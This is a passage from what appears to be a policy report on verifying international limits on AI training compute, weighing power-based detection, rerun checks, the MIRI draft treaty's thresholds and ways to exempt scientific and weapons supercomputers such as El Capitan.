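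An outside probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's current drops briefly. Their classifier also worked on language models it had not been trained on. The other programs they tested each repeated one operation, such as sorting numbers or multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. These included matrix multiplication in INT8 and FP16, the kind of operation emulation relies on, but no complete simulation. A complete simulation switches between many operations, and some of its memory-limited steps might look like a parameter update.

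A meter for a whole data centre is easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the repeating power pattern of a large training run, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results. In their model, each cycle took between about 0.7 and 2 seconds, and a meter that took two readings a second could detect it. But they compared training with inference, not simulation, and they generated both kinds of power trace with a mathematical model because companies do not publish such measurements.

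Kimpson and colleagues also tested a repeating program that did no AI work, and their classifiers labelled it as training every time. This was almost inevitable, because they had made its power trace by smoothing the one for training. The result still shows that the meter detects a rhythm, which other programs can share. For example, if a climate model runs at 26 simulated days per day and each time step covers 40 simulated seconds, it takes a step about every 1.5 seconds, well within the range for training. Whether this would cause a false alarm depends on how far the chips' power falls while they wait for one another, which nobody has measured for the detector.

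A determined operator may also be able to disguise its work, and detection fell in some of the 2026 tests when researchers tried this.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose a group of scientific centres runs 100,000 jobs in a year, 50 of them training runs, and inspectors have a test that correctly classifies 99% of training runs and 99% of other jobs. The test would flag 49 or 50 of the training runs and about 1,000 of the other jobs, so only about one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

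Inspectors would have to investigate nearly three jobs a day, almost all of them innocent. For half the alarms to be genuine, the test could wrongly flag only about one simulation in 2,000. None of the experiments included enough scientific runs to show that a classifier can do that. This table compares some alternatives:

| Test | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
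| 99% accurate, all jobs | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates, all jobs | 49 | 3,060 | 2% |
| 99% accurate, only the 1,000 largest jobs | 50 | 10 | 84% |
| Two independent 99% tests, both positive | 49 | 10 | 83% |

The second row applies rates for 30-second windows to whole jobs, so it is only a rough guide. The third assumes that all 50 training runs are among the 1,000 largest jobs, which is reasonable if the agreement concerns only large models. Under that assumption, a size limit is the easiest way to reduce false alarms. A second test would help less than the table suggests, because both tests might misclassify a simulation that has the same rhythm and matrix operations as training.

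A job correctly flagged as AI training may still be harmless, because a good classifier would flag the training of even a tiny surrogate model. Inspectors therefore need to identify what kind of job it was and estimate how many operations it performed.

### Checking work against a declaration

An operator could instead declare all its work in advance, so that inspectors would only have to look for departures from the declaration. Kimpson's experiment tested this approach with software that learned the pattern of the chip's current during declared work, which consisted of idling and two phases of running a finished language model. The software then flagged anything different, without needing examples of training. It raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

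An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. Programs unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings, the alarm stayed on for nearly all the time the chip was declared idle. Recordings also went out of date quickly. Using a reference from about four minutes of one session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the original run.

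A company serving one model could probably keep its references complete, but a scientific centre would find this much harder. Its users run many codes and change them often. A new grid or a different physical process may alter the power pattern, and recording every variation could take a large share of the machine's time. A centre could declare broader categories, such as climate simulation in general, but broader references would make undeclared work easier to miss.

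### Rerunning part of a job

Inspectors can learn much more by running some of the declared work again. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small computer that both sides have physically secured. A similar idea for AI, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) attributes to Yonadav Shavit, is a "training transcript" made of saved snapshots of a model. For a simulation, the procedure might be:

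1. The operator declares the program, its inputs, the chips it used and the time it took. It also saves the state of the calculation at regular intervals.
2. The operator gives inspectors a short cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state, which would no longer match if anyone altered the state later.
3. After the job, inspectors choose some intervals at random.
4. The trusted cluster starts from the saved state at the beginning of each chosen interval, runs the program and compares the result with the next saved state.
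5. Inspectors add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the machine could have done in the same time.

Choosing intervals at random lets inspectors rerun only a small share of them. If the operator has misreported 5% of the intervals in a long run and inspectors rerun 60, the chance that they find no false ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. For a run with 10,000 intervals, this takes 0.6% of the original computing. If only 1% of the intervals were false, inspectors would need to rerun about 300 for the same chance of catching the operator.

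For open science, rerunning the program also lets inspectors tell a simulation from AI training, which is difficult for classifiers. Inspectors have the code, so they can check whether it updates a grid or trains a model. They can also find any surrogate model inside it and count the operations used to train it.

Checking a simulation by rerunning part of it raises its own technical problems. El Capitan's accelerators have about 5.8 petabytes of memory, so a small cluster could not hold the state of its largest jobs. When each cell depends only on its neighbours, inspectors could rerun one chip's block of the grid if the operator had also recorded the values arriving from the blocks around it. They would need much more data to check codes that solve for all cells at once. A rerun may also give slightly different results because parallel computers do not always add numbers in the same order,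 and in a weather model small differences grow. Inspectors would have to rerun short intervals and accept small discrepancies, or require arithmetic that gives identical results each time.

Rerunning confirms that the declared work took place, but the machine may also have done other work. The comparison of totals in step 5 is supposed to reveal it, and power meters become more useful here. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that if inspectors can rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most computation that could go undetected by a power meter falls from 1.16 times the machine's capacity to 0.059 times. They used measurements from A100s, but if the same fraction applied to El Capitan, 5.9% of its HPL-MxP speed would complete the example training run in about 70 days.

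### Secret codes under inspection

A weapons laboratory could not hand over the program, inputs and saved states needed to rerun a simulation. The program contains methods that the laboratory developed with data from nuclear tests, the inputs describe the shape and materials of a weapon, and each saved state shows how the weapon behaves as it explodes. An inspector who could rerun the job could also change the inputs and run it again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not give such files to an international team.

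Measurements from outside the machine reveal less but still carry information. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the structure of a neural network from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A sensitive probe might similarly pick up something about a weapons code, such as its sequence of calculations. Rahman and Tajdari's readings, taken once a second, probably reveal much less. Yet another state might learn from even a simple record of large jobs when designers were working on a new warhead or investigating a fault.

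These problems make false alarms far more serious at a weapons laboratory. A climate centre can clear up a mistake by showing inspectors the program, but a weapons laboratory would have to refuse, and inspectors could not tell from the refusal whether the job was a warhead simulation or a forbidden training run.

Recordings of open simulations on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, could help a little. Rahman and Tajdari's success with unfamiliar GPUs suggests that a classifier trained on these recordings would transfer to El Capitan. But the classified programs would not be in its training data, and the references in Kimpson's method varied even between sessions on a single chip.

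### Equipment that answers yes or no

Arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem, in which an inspector has to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning its design. One proposed instrument measures the radiation from the container, compares it with a stored template from a genuine warhead and shows only a green or red light. Kimpson likens the recordings of declared work to these templates.

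On a weapons computer, a sealed box could hold recordings of the declared simulations and compare them with the electrical current the chips draw. The laboratory would need to be sure that the box could not store or transmit anything else, and the inspectors would need to be sure that the laboratory had not tampered with it. Trusting the recordings is harder, because inspectors must be sure that the laboratory was running a simulation when it made them, but they may not look at the program. They could at least test the box by having the machine run a known training program and checking that the box's light turned red, if the laboratory allowed outside software on a classified machine.

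The trusted cluster could work the same way. It would stay inside the laboratory, rerun parts of the secret job and report only whether the results matched. But a match would not prove the job was a simulation, because a declared training run would match too. The cluster would also have to examine the program and report whether it trained a model. Baker and colleagues treat this check as a separate task from confirming that the declared work ran. Inspectors could test the software for it on open codes, but they would have to trust its results on secret ones.

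Nvidia's H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel already have a feature that could support such checks, called confidential computing. It runs a program in a protected part of the chip, which can then issue a signed statement about the program without revealing its code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove facts about their work and share only the result, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that such statements can confirm where a program came from and that it ran in isolation, but not how it used the chip. Other states would also have to trust the manufacturer, which might be based in the country under inspection.

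Most of this equipment is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues listed trusted clusters, sensors, devices for intercepting traffic between chips, and tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still had to develop or build. In 2025 they expected that operators could probably get around technical checks until that work had progressed substantially. The 2026 experiments showed that a sensor can work on one chip, but a weapons computer has tens of thousands of chips and runs programs that no outside researcher has recorded.

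Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need little new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them closer to ready but are unsure how well they would work. At a weapons laboratory, secrecy laws would limit what staff could tell a foreign inspector. Staff might still be allowed to say whether a machine had trained a large language model, since the answer would reveal nothing about a warhead.

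## Draft agreements and the size of science machines, 2022 to 2026

The wording of an agreement would determine how much checking a scientific centre faces. States have not yet concluded an agreement on compute, but several AI laws already use counts of training operations, and researchers have drafted international rules that go much further. The laws mostly do not cover science, while the most detailed draft covers every large scientific computer but allows exceptions.

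### Research exclusions in existing law

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Because the Act regulates AI models and systems rather than the computers that produce them, it does not need to distinguish a climate simulation from a training run.

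In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on computing clusters that could do 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal links, whatever the owner's field of work. El Capitan's chips have a combined FP8 peak of 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under the cluster threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

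Two states then passed laws that also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

Governments could grant these exclusions with little risk. A university outside the New York law does not have to write safety plans or report incidents, and abuse of the exclusion would not harm others much. In an agreement meant to assure one state that another is not training large models, the same wording would let a government train them at a university.

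### Excluding sites by their hardware

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a different way to leave some computers out. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants states to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. Inspectors would first locate the world's AI computing, then check only the sites that could support a large training run. They could exclude a site because it has no AI chips, using a definition like the one in US export controls, or because it has only a few.

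This would help a weather centre that runs on ordinary processors, but not El Capitan. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even small sites could safely be left out. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several places, so a state might combine sites with, say, 5,000 chips each. Venado at Los Alamos has 2,560 GPUs, about half that number.

They also favour limits on the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections inside it and very slow ones to the outside. The group could still run a finished language model for users, since text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run.

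Such a limit would restrict large simulations as much as training. Suppose each chip holds a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, with five FP64 numbers per cell. One face of the block has a million cells and takes up 40 megabytes, about as much data as 10,000 pages of text. A chip at the edge of its group would have to send that much out of the group at every time step.

### The MIRI draft treaty

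A year later the same institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold AI training below a fixed size, possibly for decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and describe their numbers as guesses.

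| Line in the draft | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chip cluster | over 16 H100-equivalents | must be in a declared and monitored facility |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | training needs advance approval |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | ban on further training of an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | ban on training |

An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which the draft sets at 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, or a TPP of 15,840. TPP is a measure taken from US export rules. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size running at half its FP8 peak would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose the limit so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident and nobody could train a prohibited model on unmonitored chips in a reasonable time.

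The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-GPU servers in one building, which many university departments could own, and "every supercomputer". "Every supercomputer" is slightly too broad by the draft's own numbers. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a TPP of 253,440, which a machine built from ordinary processors, with no extra speed in short number formats, reaches at an FP64 peak of about 4 petaFLOP/s. The last machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list scored 2.857 petaFLOP/s on HPL, as 翁 reports, and its peak must be somewhat higher. The limit is therefore near the bottom of the list for machines without accelerators and far below it for machines with them.

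Scher and colleagues avoid relying on a definition of an AI chip because they see no clear boundary between AI chips and others. Their draft agreement would require states to monitor any cluster that exceeds the limit and could train or run AI. This addresses the problem LineShine poses for rules about GPUs. LineShine's 45,400 processors, at a TPP of roughly 3,900 each, come to about 11,200 H100-equivalents.

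Within 120 days, the state would have to register each covered cluster's location, the number and type of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitoring would be continuous and on site, using inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, declarations of work and reruns of some of that work. If the technical body decided that these methods could not give enough assurance, the cluster's owner would have to switch the chips off. That requirement is severe for a weapons laboratory because inspectors may not read its codes.

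### What counts as a training run

The draft's limits on operations apply only to a training run, which the draft defines as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. A warhead or climate simulation of any size can therefore go ahead without an exemption, provided inspectors accept that it is a simulation.

Most AI training in science would also fall below the thresholds. The small surrogate model described earlier takes about 10¹³ operations to train, a billionth of the Monitored Threshold. Training the largest version of ORBIT, a climate model with up to 113 billion parameters, took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, half the threshold. A centre could train either model without telling anyone, though its machine would still be monitored.

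Projects that combine simulation with AI training are harder to classify. For example, a program might learn to control a fusion plasma by trial and error on a simulator. Its neural network could be tiny even if the simulator used all of El Capitan, which would perform 10²² operations in 92 minutes at HPL speed. The draft does not specify whether the simulator's operations count towards the training run. If they do, a modest AI project could need international approval, but if they don't, a state could try to relabel part of a large training run as simulation.

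The draft also defines AI widely, covering systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede the definition is "possibly too broad". Climate modellers routinely adjust the parameters in their cloud formulas until the results match observations, sometimes with automated search. Few people would call this AI training, but a climate model that replaces the cloud formulas with a neural network would probably qualify as AI.

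The draft counts either the total number of operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. An FP8 operation therefore counts in full, and a state could not lower its declared total by training in a different format. The draft gives no conversion for longer formats, but if the conversion follows bit length, as TPP does, one FP64 operation would count as four FP16 operations.

### Carve-outs and sensitive sites

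The draft allows "specific carveouts" from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. A carve-out can permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, or create a presumption of approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto a carve-out. A European weather centre that wanted to train a forecasting model with 10²⁵ FLOP would need both governments to accept the exception.

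In a separate article on research, Scher and colleagues would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but they name climate modelling and materials science among the applications that states should permit and encourage. A climate centre would still have to follow the cluster rules and the limits on training, because the article exempts its field only from the research ban.

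Another clause lets the technical body restrict which number formats chips may use, so that inspectors can distinguish AI work from other work. A centre might, for example, agree to switch off the short formats on its chips. On El Capitan, this would cut the peak speed available for training to about an eighth. On chips that emulate FP64, it would also remove most of their capacity for scientific work.

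The most important provision for nuclear weapons laboratories is "differentiated verification". The technical body would match its methods to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated equipment and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. Scher and colleagues give military and intelligence data centres as examples. They note that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

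The two criteria conflict at El Capitan. Its secrecy is a reason to allow less access, but AMD optimised the machine's chips for AI and the laboratory plans to use them for AI work, which are reasons to allow more. The draft does not rank the criteria, so the negotiators would have to decide site by site how much access to allow.

The provision also leaves a gap, because it relaxes the monitoring of chips but not the approval of training. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the technical body's staff must have supervised access to the code and data. The commentary says that safeguards should protect classified data, but the staff would still see it. Livermore would therefore need a Chinese inspector on site to train a medium-sized model on classified documents. It could avoid this by staying below the threshold, which would let it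 train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens.

### Chip supply and withdrawal

Some of the draft's other articles would affect science even if every simulation were exempt. The draft bans designing faster or more efficient AI chips and advancing the methods for making them. It also lets the council cap annual production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. Scientific computing has depended on improvements in commercial chips, which are largely why El Capitan does about 150 times as much FP64 arithmetic per watt as Roadrunner did in 2008. A chip with only FP64 units might fall outside the ban, but the draft's definition of AI chips can include any hardware that users could effectively repurpose for AI.

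Sales of AI chips to countries outside the coalition would face a presumption of denial, with no exception for weather services or universities. Other advanced chips, which under the draft include those made on processes as old as 28 nanometres, would still require authorisation and tracking.

A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over all its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. For a nuclear power, these would include the weapons laboratories' computers. In 1995, President Clinton made US support for the test ban conditional on the right to leave it and on a stewardship programme that relied on simulation. Under this draft, a government that left because it no longer trusted the others would lose the computers it relies on to maintain its weapons without testing. The weapons laboratories would probably oppose this clause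 more strongly than any inspection.

| Rule | Main line | Treatment of science |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; clusters of 10²⁰ per second | size decides, not purpose |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | leaves out models solely for research and systems solely for national security |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | leaves out academic research at universities |
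| Scher and Thiergart | agreed limit on training | may leave out sites without many AI chips |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; clusters of 16 H100-equivalents | covers supercomputers, with carve-outs and varied checks |

### How quickly El Capitan reaches the thresholds

TOP500 lists 11,340,000 cores for El Capitan, which corresponds to exactly 45,000 MI300A chips. Each chip's FP16 peak of 981 teraFLOP/s is 99% of the draft's figure for an H100, so El Capitan equals about 44,600 H100s by this measure.

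No training run reaches the peak speed. The trillion-parameter test on Frontier sustained 32% of it. At 35%, El Capitan would perform

45,000 × 981 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The table compares this with speeds on two benchmarks. HPL represents simulations that consist mostly of dense matrix products, and HPCG represents simulations limited by memory access. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan's HPCG speed as 17.41 petaFLOP/s.

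| Operations | AI training at 35% of FP16 peak | Simulation at HPL speed | Simulation at HPCG speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 11 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6.6 days |
| 10²³ | 1.8 hours | 15 hours | 66 days |
| 10²⁴ | 18 hours | 6.4 days | 1.8 years |
| 10²⁵ | 7.5 days | 64 days | 18 years |
| 10²⁶ | 11 weeks | 1.8 years | 180 years |

The first column is based on cautious assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50% of peak, which would let El Capitan reach 10²⁴ in a little over six hours. But using all 45,000 chips on one model is difficult, because each update would have to draw on a very large batch of text. A state could more easily train for a week on a tenth of the machine, which is about the size of Tuolumne.

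A dense simulation on the whole machine would also take about a week to perform the same number of operations. The materials calculation on Frontier ran at 660 petaFLOP/s, which is fast enough to pass 10²² operations in just over four hours and 10²⁴ in 17 days. If an agreement limited all computing above these totals, it would stop some of the best uses of the largest machines. So it has to limit training in particular, and whether this works then depends largely on how it defines a training run and whether inspectors can recognise one.

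Inspectors could use the last column to check whether a reported workload is plausible. A simulation limited by memory access would need almost two years to perform the operations that a training run completes in 18 hours. If a climate centre reported such a simulation but its meters showed 10²⁴ low-precision operations in a day, inspectors would have good reason to question the report. Emulating FP64 would weaken this check because it replaces each FP64 operation with dozens of low-precision ones.

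A run of this size would produce a useful model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. El Capitan could match that in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues also cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, so the same amount of computing should produce more capable models over time. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. This trend is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as computing.

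### Science machines and the world's AI computing

Commercial clusters are now far larger than even the largest science machines. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, follows with 1.0 million, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 818,000.

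Epoch's unit compares chips by their 8-bit speed, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, while the draft treaty uses FP16 or TPP. The two methods give almost the same result for the MI300A, but Frontier's older chips have no FP8 units and would count for less in Epoch's unit. The times below assume 35% of FP16 peak, and the science machines' capacities use the draft's definition.

| System | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
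|---|---|---|
| Limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft | 16 | 5.7 years |
| Venado | 2,600 | 13 days |
| LineShine | 11,200 | 3 days |
| Frontier | 14,600 | 2.3 days |
| El Capitan | 44,600 | 18 hours |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 10 hours |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 43 minutes |

LineShine's total in H100-equivalents probably understates its usefulness, since the unit is based on peak speed. LineShine has a quarter as many H100-equivalents as El Capitan but ran the HPL-MxP benchmark at almost half the speed.

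The gap in computing capacity between science and industry has widened quickly. When El Capitan first led the TOP500 in November 2024, the largest AI data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's record of the largest sites, and El Capitan had 45% of that capacity. The figure fell to 22% by May 2025 and 9% by the end of that year, and it is now 4%. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months. If Meta's Hyperion site reaches the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch projects for January 2028, El Capitan will have about 1% of the largest site's capacity.

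El Capitan's share of the world total is much smaller, at 0.2%. Epoch estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025.

Only a rough estimate is possible for all scientific machines together. The 500 systems on the TOP500 list have a combined HPL speed of 19.57 exaFLOP/s. If each had as many H100-equivalents per unit of HPL speed as El Capitan, the list would total about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4% of the chips sold. LineShine and Frontier have fewer per unit of speed, while machines with the newest Nvidia chips have more. The list includes some commercial systems and omits some scientific ones.

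Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* gives a much higher figure for the public sector. Private companies' share of AI computing in that database rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, leaving 20% for governments and universities. The database covers large clusters whose details Epoch could find, and public laboratories publish more than companies do, so 20% is probably too high. The public share is falling in both sources. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold.

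Exempting science machines would thus leave nearly all of the world's AI computing under an agreement's rules. That is reassuring if the agreement aims to slow AI development as a whole, but much less so if it sets a fixed limit on training, because El Capitan is about 2,800 times the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Once inspectors were monitoring commercial sites, exempt science machines could be the largest computers on which a state could train a model unobserved.

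An exemption would also benefit some states more than others. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. LineShine has 14% of Horinger's capacity, whereas El Capitan has 4% of Colossus 2's. But El Capitan is four times the size of LineShine, so American and Chinese negotiators could each argue that exempting science favoured the other side.

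## Ways to exempt science, and how each would fare

Negotiators could exempt science based on a computer's owner, a list of named machines, number format, total operations, the declared purpose of the work, or the share of a machine's time that goes to AI. Each option would exempt different work and require inspectors to check different things. Negotiators would have to decide how much science to exempt before choosing one.

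### The dispute over a broad exemption

Governments have made the case for exemption mostly by granting exemptions. The EU's AI Act excludes models developed solely for research and systems used solely for national security, and the nuclear test ban does not cover simulation. The practical argument is that there are few large science machines, their owners publish most of their names and speeds, and they hold only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. Weapons laboratories will also not let foreign inspectors read their simulation codes, so the nuclear powers might refuse to take part in an agreement that required it.

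Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. They consider this trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt most university clusters but not El Capitan.

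Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty covers every supercomputer, reject the argument that a small share of chips can safely go unmonitored. They argue that the risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" and not only on their proportion of the total. They are discussing chips made before an agreement, but the reasoning applies equally to scientific supercomputers. El Capitan alone could reach their draft's limit of 10²⁴ training operations in 18 hours.

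Another problem is that a government may own the science machine. A government has a reason to catch a company that breaks its law by training a forbidden model, but a national laboratory might train one on the government's orders. The US Energy Department owns El Capitan and also leads the Genesis Mission, so developing AI is already part of its work.

Secrecy is the strongest argument for an exemption, but while it justifies hiding the codes, it doesn't justify leaving a machine free to train AI. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to govern even very sensitive uses of AI, so they look for checks that protect secrets. One of their best practices is to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. A weapons laboratory could do this by running its AI on a separate machine that inspectors may enter. But the laboratories are moving toward running AI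 and simulation on the same machines. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its classified Venado machine and plans to use Mission and Vision for both.

The table applies the six designs to four cases. A good exemption would cover the first three cases but not the fourth, a language model that a state secretly trains with more than 10²⁴ operations. Evo 2 is a genome model that researchers trained on rented chips.

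| Exemption by | Warhead simulation in FP64, El Capitan | Emulated simulation, Mission | Evo 2, rented chips | Secret language model, El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | free | free | caught | free |
| Listed machine | free | free if listed | caught | free |
| Number format (FP64 only) | free | caught | caught | free, but about 8 times slower |
| Total operations (10²⁴ per project) | free if memory limits its speed | caught early | caught | caught |
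| Declared purpose, with checks | free if inspectors can confirm it | free if inspectors can confirm it | free | caught if the checks work |
| Share of machine time | free | free if the meter recognises it | caught | free up to the permitted share |

### National laboratories and universities

An exemption for national laboratories and universities would place almost no burden on their scientists. Inspectors would have to establish who owns and uses a computer, but would not need to see any programs. Even these checks can fail, as they did when the Beijing weather centre let weapons researchers use its machine.

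Ownership is also easy to change. A government could add a million H100-equivalents to the exempt total, without moving any chips, by buying a commercial data centre and putting it under a national laboratory.

The same rule would catch scientists who rent their computing. NVIDIA gave the Evo 2 project access to 2,000 H100s through a service in Amazon's cloud. Evo 2's developers came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, as well as four universities and three companies. Drafters could exempt users instead of owners. A project like this might then qualify, but so might an AI company that recruited a few professors as partners.

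### A list of named machines

Arms agreements have named individual objects before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the warships each power had to scrap. Its members also exchanged inventories of their largest ships, with tonnages, and promised to tell one another when they replaced one. A compute agreement could list exempt computers the same way and record their chips instead of tonnage.

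Inspectors would have a fairly simple task under this design because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a cap on how much computing a state owns requires no check on how the state uses it. They would count the chips in each listed machine and look for undeclared ones elsewhere. At a weapons laboratory, they could count the chips before a new machine moved to a classified network, since El Capitan did several months of open work before its move.

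The list would have to specify hardware as well as names, since an upgrade like the one that turned Jaguar into Titan can make a machine ten times as fast. If every such upgrade needed the other side's consent, scientists might wait years for a faster computer. If the agreement allowed only replacements of equal capacity, simulation would stop benefiting from better chips. This would soon affect climate scientists, because simulating a century at the finest resolution can still take years.

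A short list of exempt supercomputers would cover very little of the world's computing. El Capitan, Frontier, LineShine and Venado together have about 73,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. But nobody would check what the exempt machines ran, and even Venado, the smallest of the four, could perform 10²⁴ operations in 13 days.

### Chips held to FP64

A number-format rule would exempt any machine that computes only in FP64. It relies on AI training being much faster in short formats. The peaks below, from the data sheet for the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, show the size of the difference (AMD 2025). The times assume 45,000 chips running at 35% of peak.

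| Format | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Speed relative to FP16 | El Capitan's time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, matrix units | 1,961.2 | 2 | 9 hours |
| FP16, matrix units | 980.6 | 1 | 18 hours |
| FP64, matrix units | 122.6 | 1/8 | 6 days |
| FP64, ordinary units | 61.3 | 1/16 | 12 days |

Training on an MI300A restricted to FP64 would be about eight times slower than in FP16 (980.6 ÷ 122.6 = 8.0). Also banning use of the FP64 matrix units would raise the slowdown to 16 times, but it would slow the materials codes that depend on those units too.

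A complete training run would probably take at most eight times as long in FP64 as in FP16. Some training steps are limited by memory bandwidth, and these would take only four times as long, because an FP64 number takes up four times as much memory as an FP16 number. If matrix multiplication took three-fifths of the original time, about the share that Ivanov and colleagues measured for an early language model, the whole run would take 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 times as long.

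A programmer could recover more speed by packing two short numbers into one long one. To multiply both 12 and 34 by 5, for example, a computer can multiply 12,034 by 5 and read both answers, 60 and 170, from the result, 60,170. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, enough to hold two separate sums of about 1,000 eight-bit products each. In principle, this doubles the number of useful multiplications, though the time spent packing and unpacking would reduce the gain.

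The delay would be an obstacle on a small machine. Even if FP64 were also only eight times slower on Venado, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take more than three months there instead of 13 days. The same run would still take less than a week on El Capitan, so the format rule alone would not keep the largest machines below a strict limit.

Inspectors would have to confirm that the short number formats stayed off. The surest way would be to use chips without them, but none of the largest machines does. LineShine's processors come closest, and even they run faster in short formats. A software lock would be cheaper, but because the owner controls the machine, inspectors would need physical access to be confident that the lock was still working.

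The rule's wording would matter too. Weather centres that forecast in FP32 would want it to allow 32-bit formats. Allowing FP32 itself seems harmless on the MI300A, whose matrix units run it no faster than FP64. But a rule that allowed "32-bit formats" could also let in TF32, which occupies 32 bits in memory but is multiplied with only about as much precision as FP16. AMD lists the chip's TF32 speed as 490.3 trillion operations per second, so allowing TF32 could cut the slowdown from eight times to two.

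The larger objection is that some science no longer needs strong FP64 hardware, because emulation can produce matrix products of FP64 quality on low-precision units. Limiting Nvidia's Rubin to native FP64 would take away five-sixths of the speed it can reach with emulation, and a B300 would lose more than 98%. The rule would slow scientists' work most on the chips where it slowed AI training most. It would also restrict surrogate models and climate AI such as ORBIT, which trains in BF16.

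### A ceiling on operations

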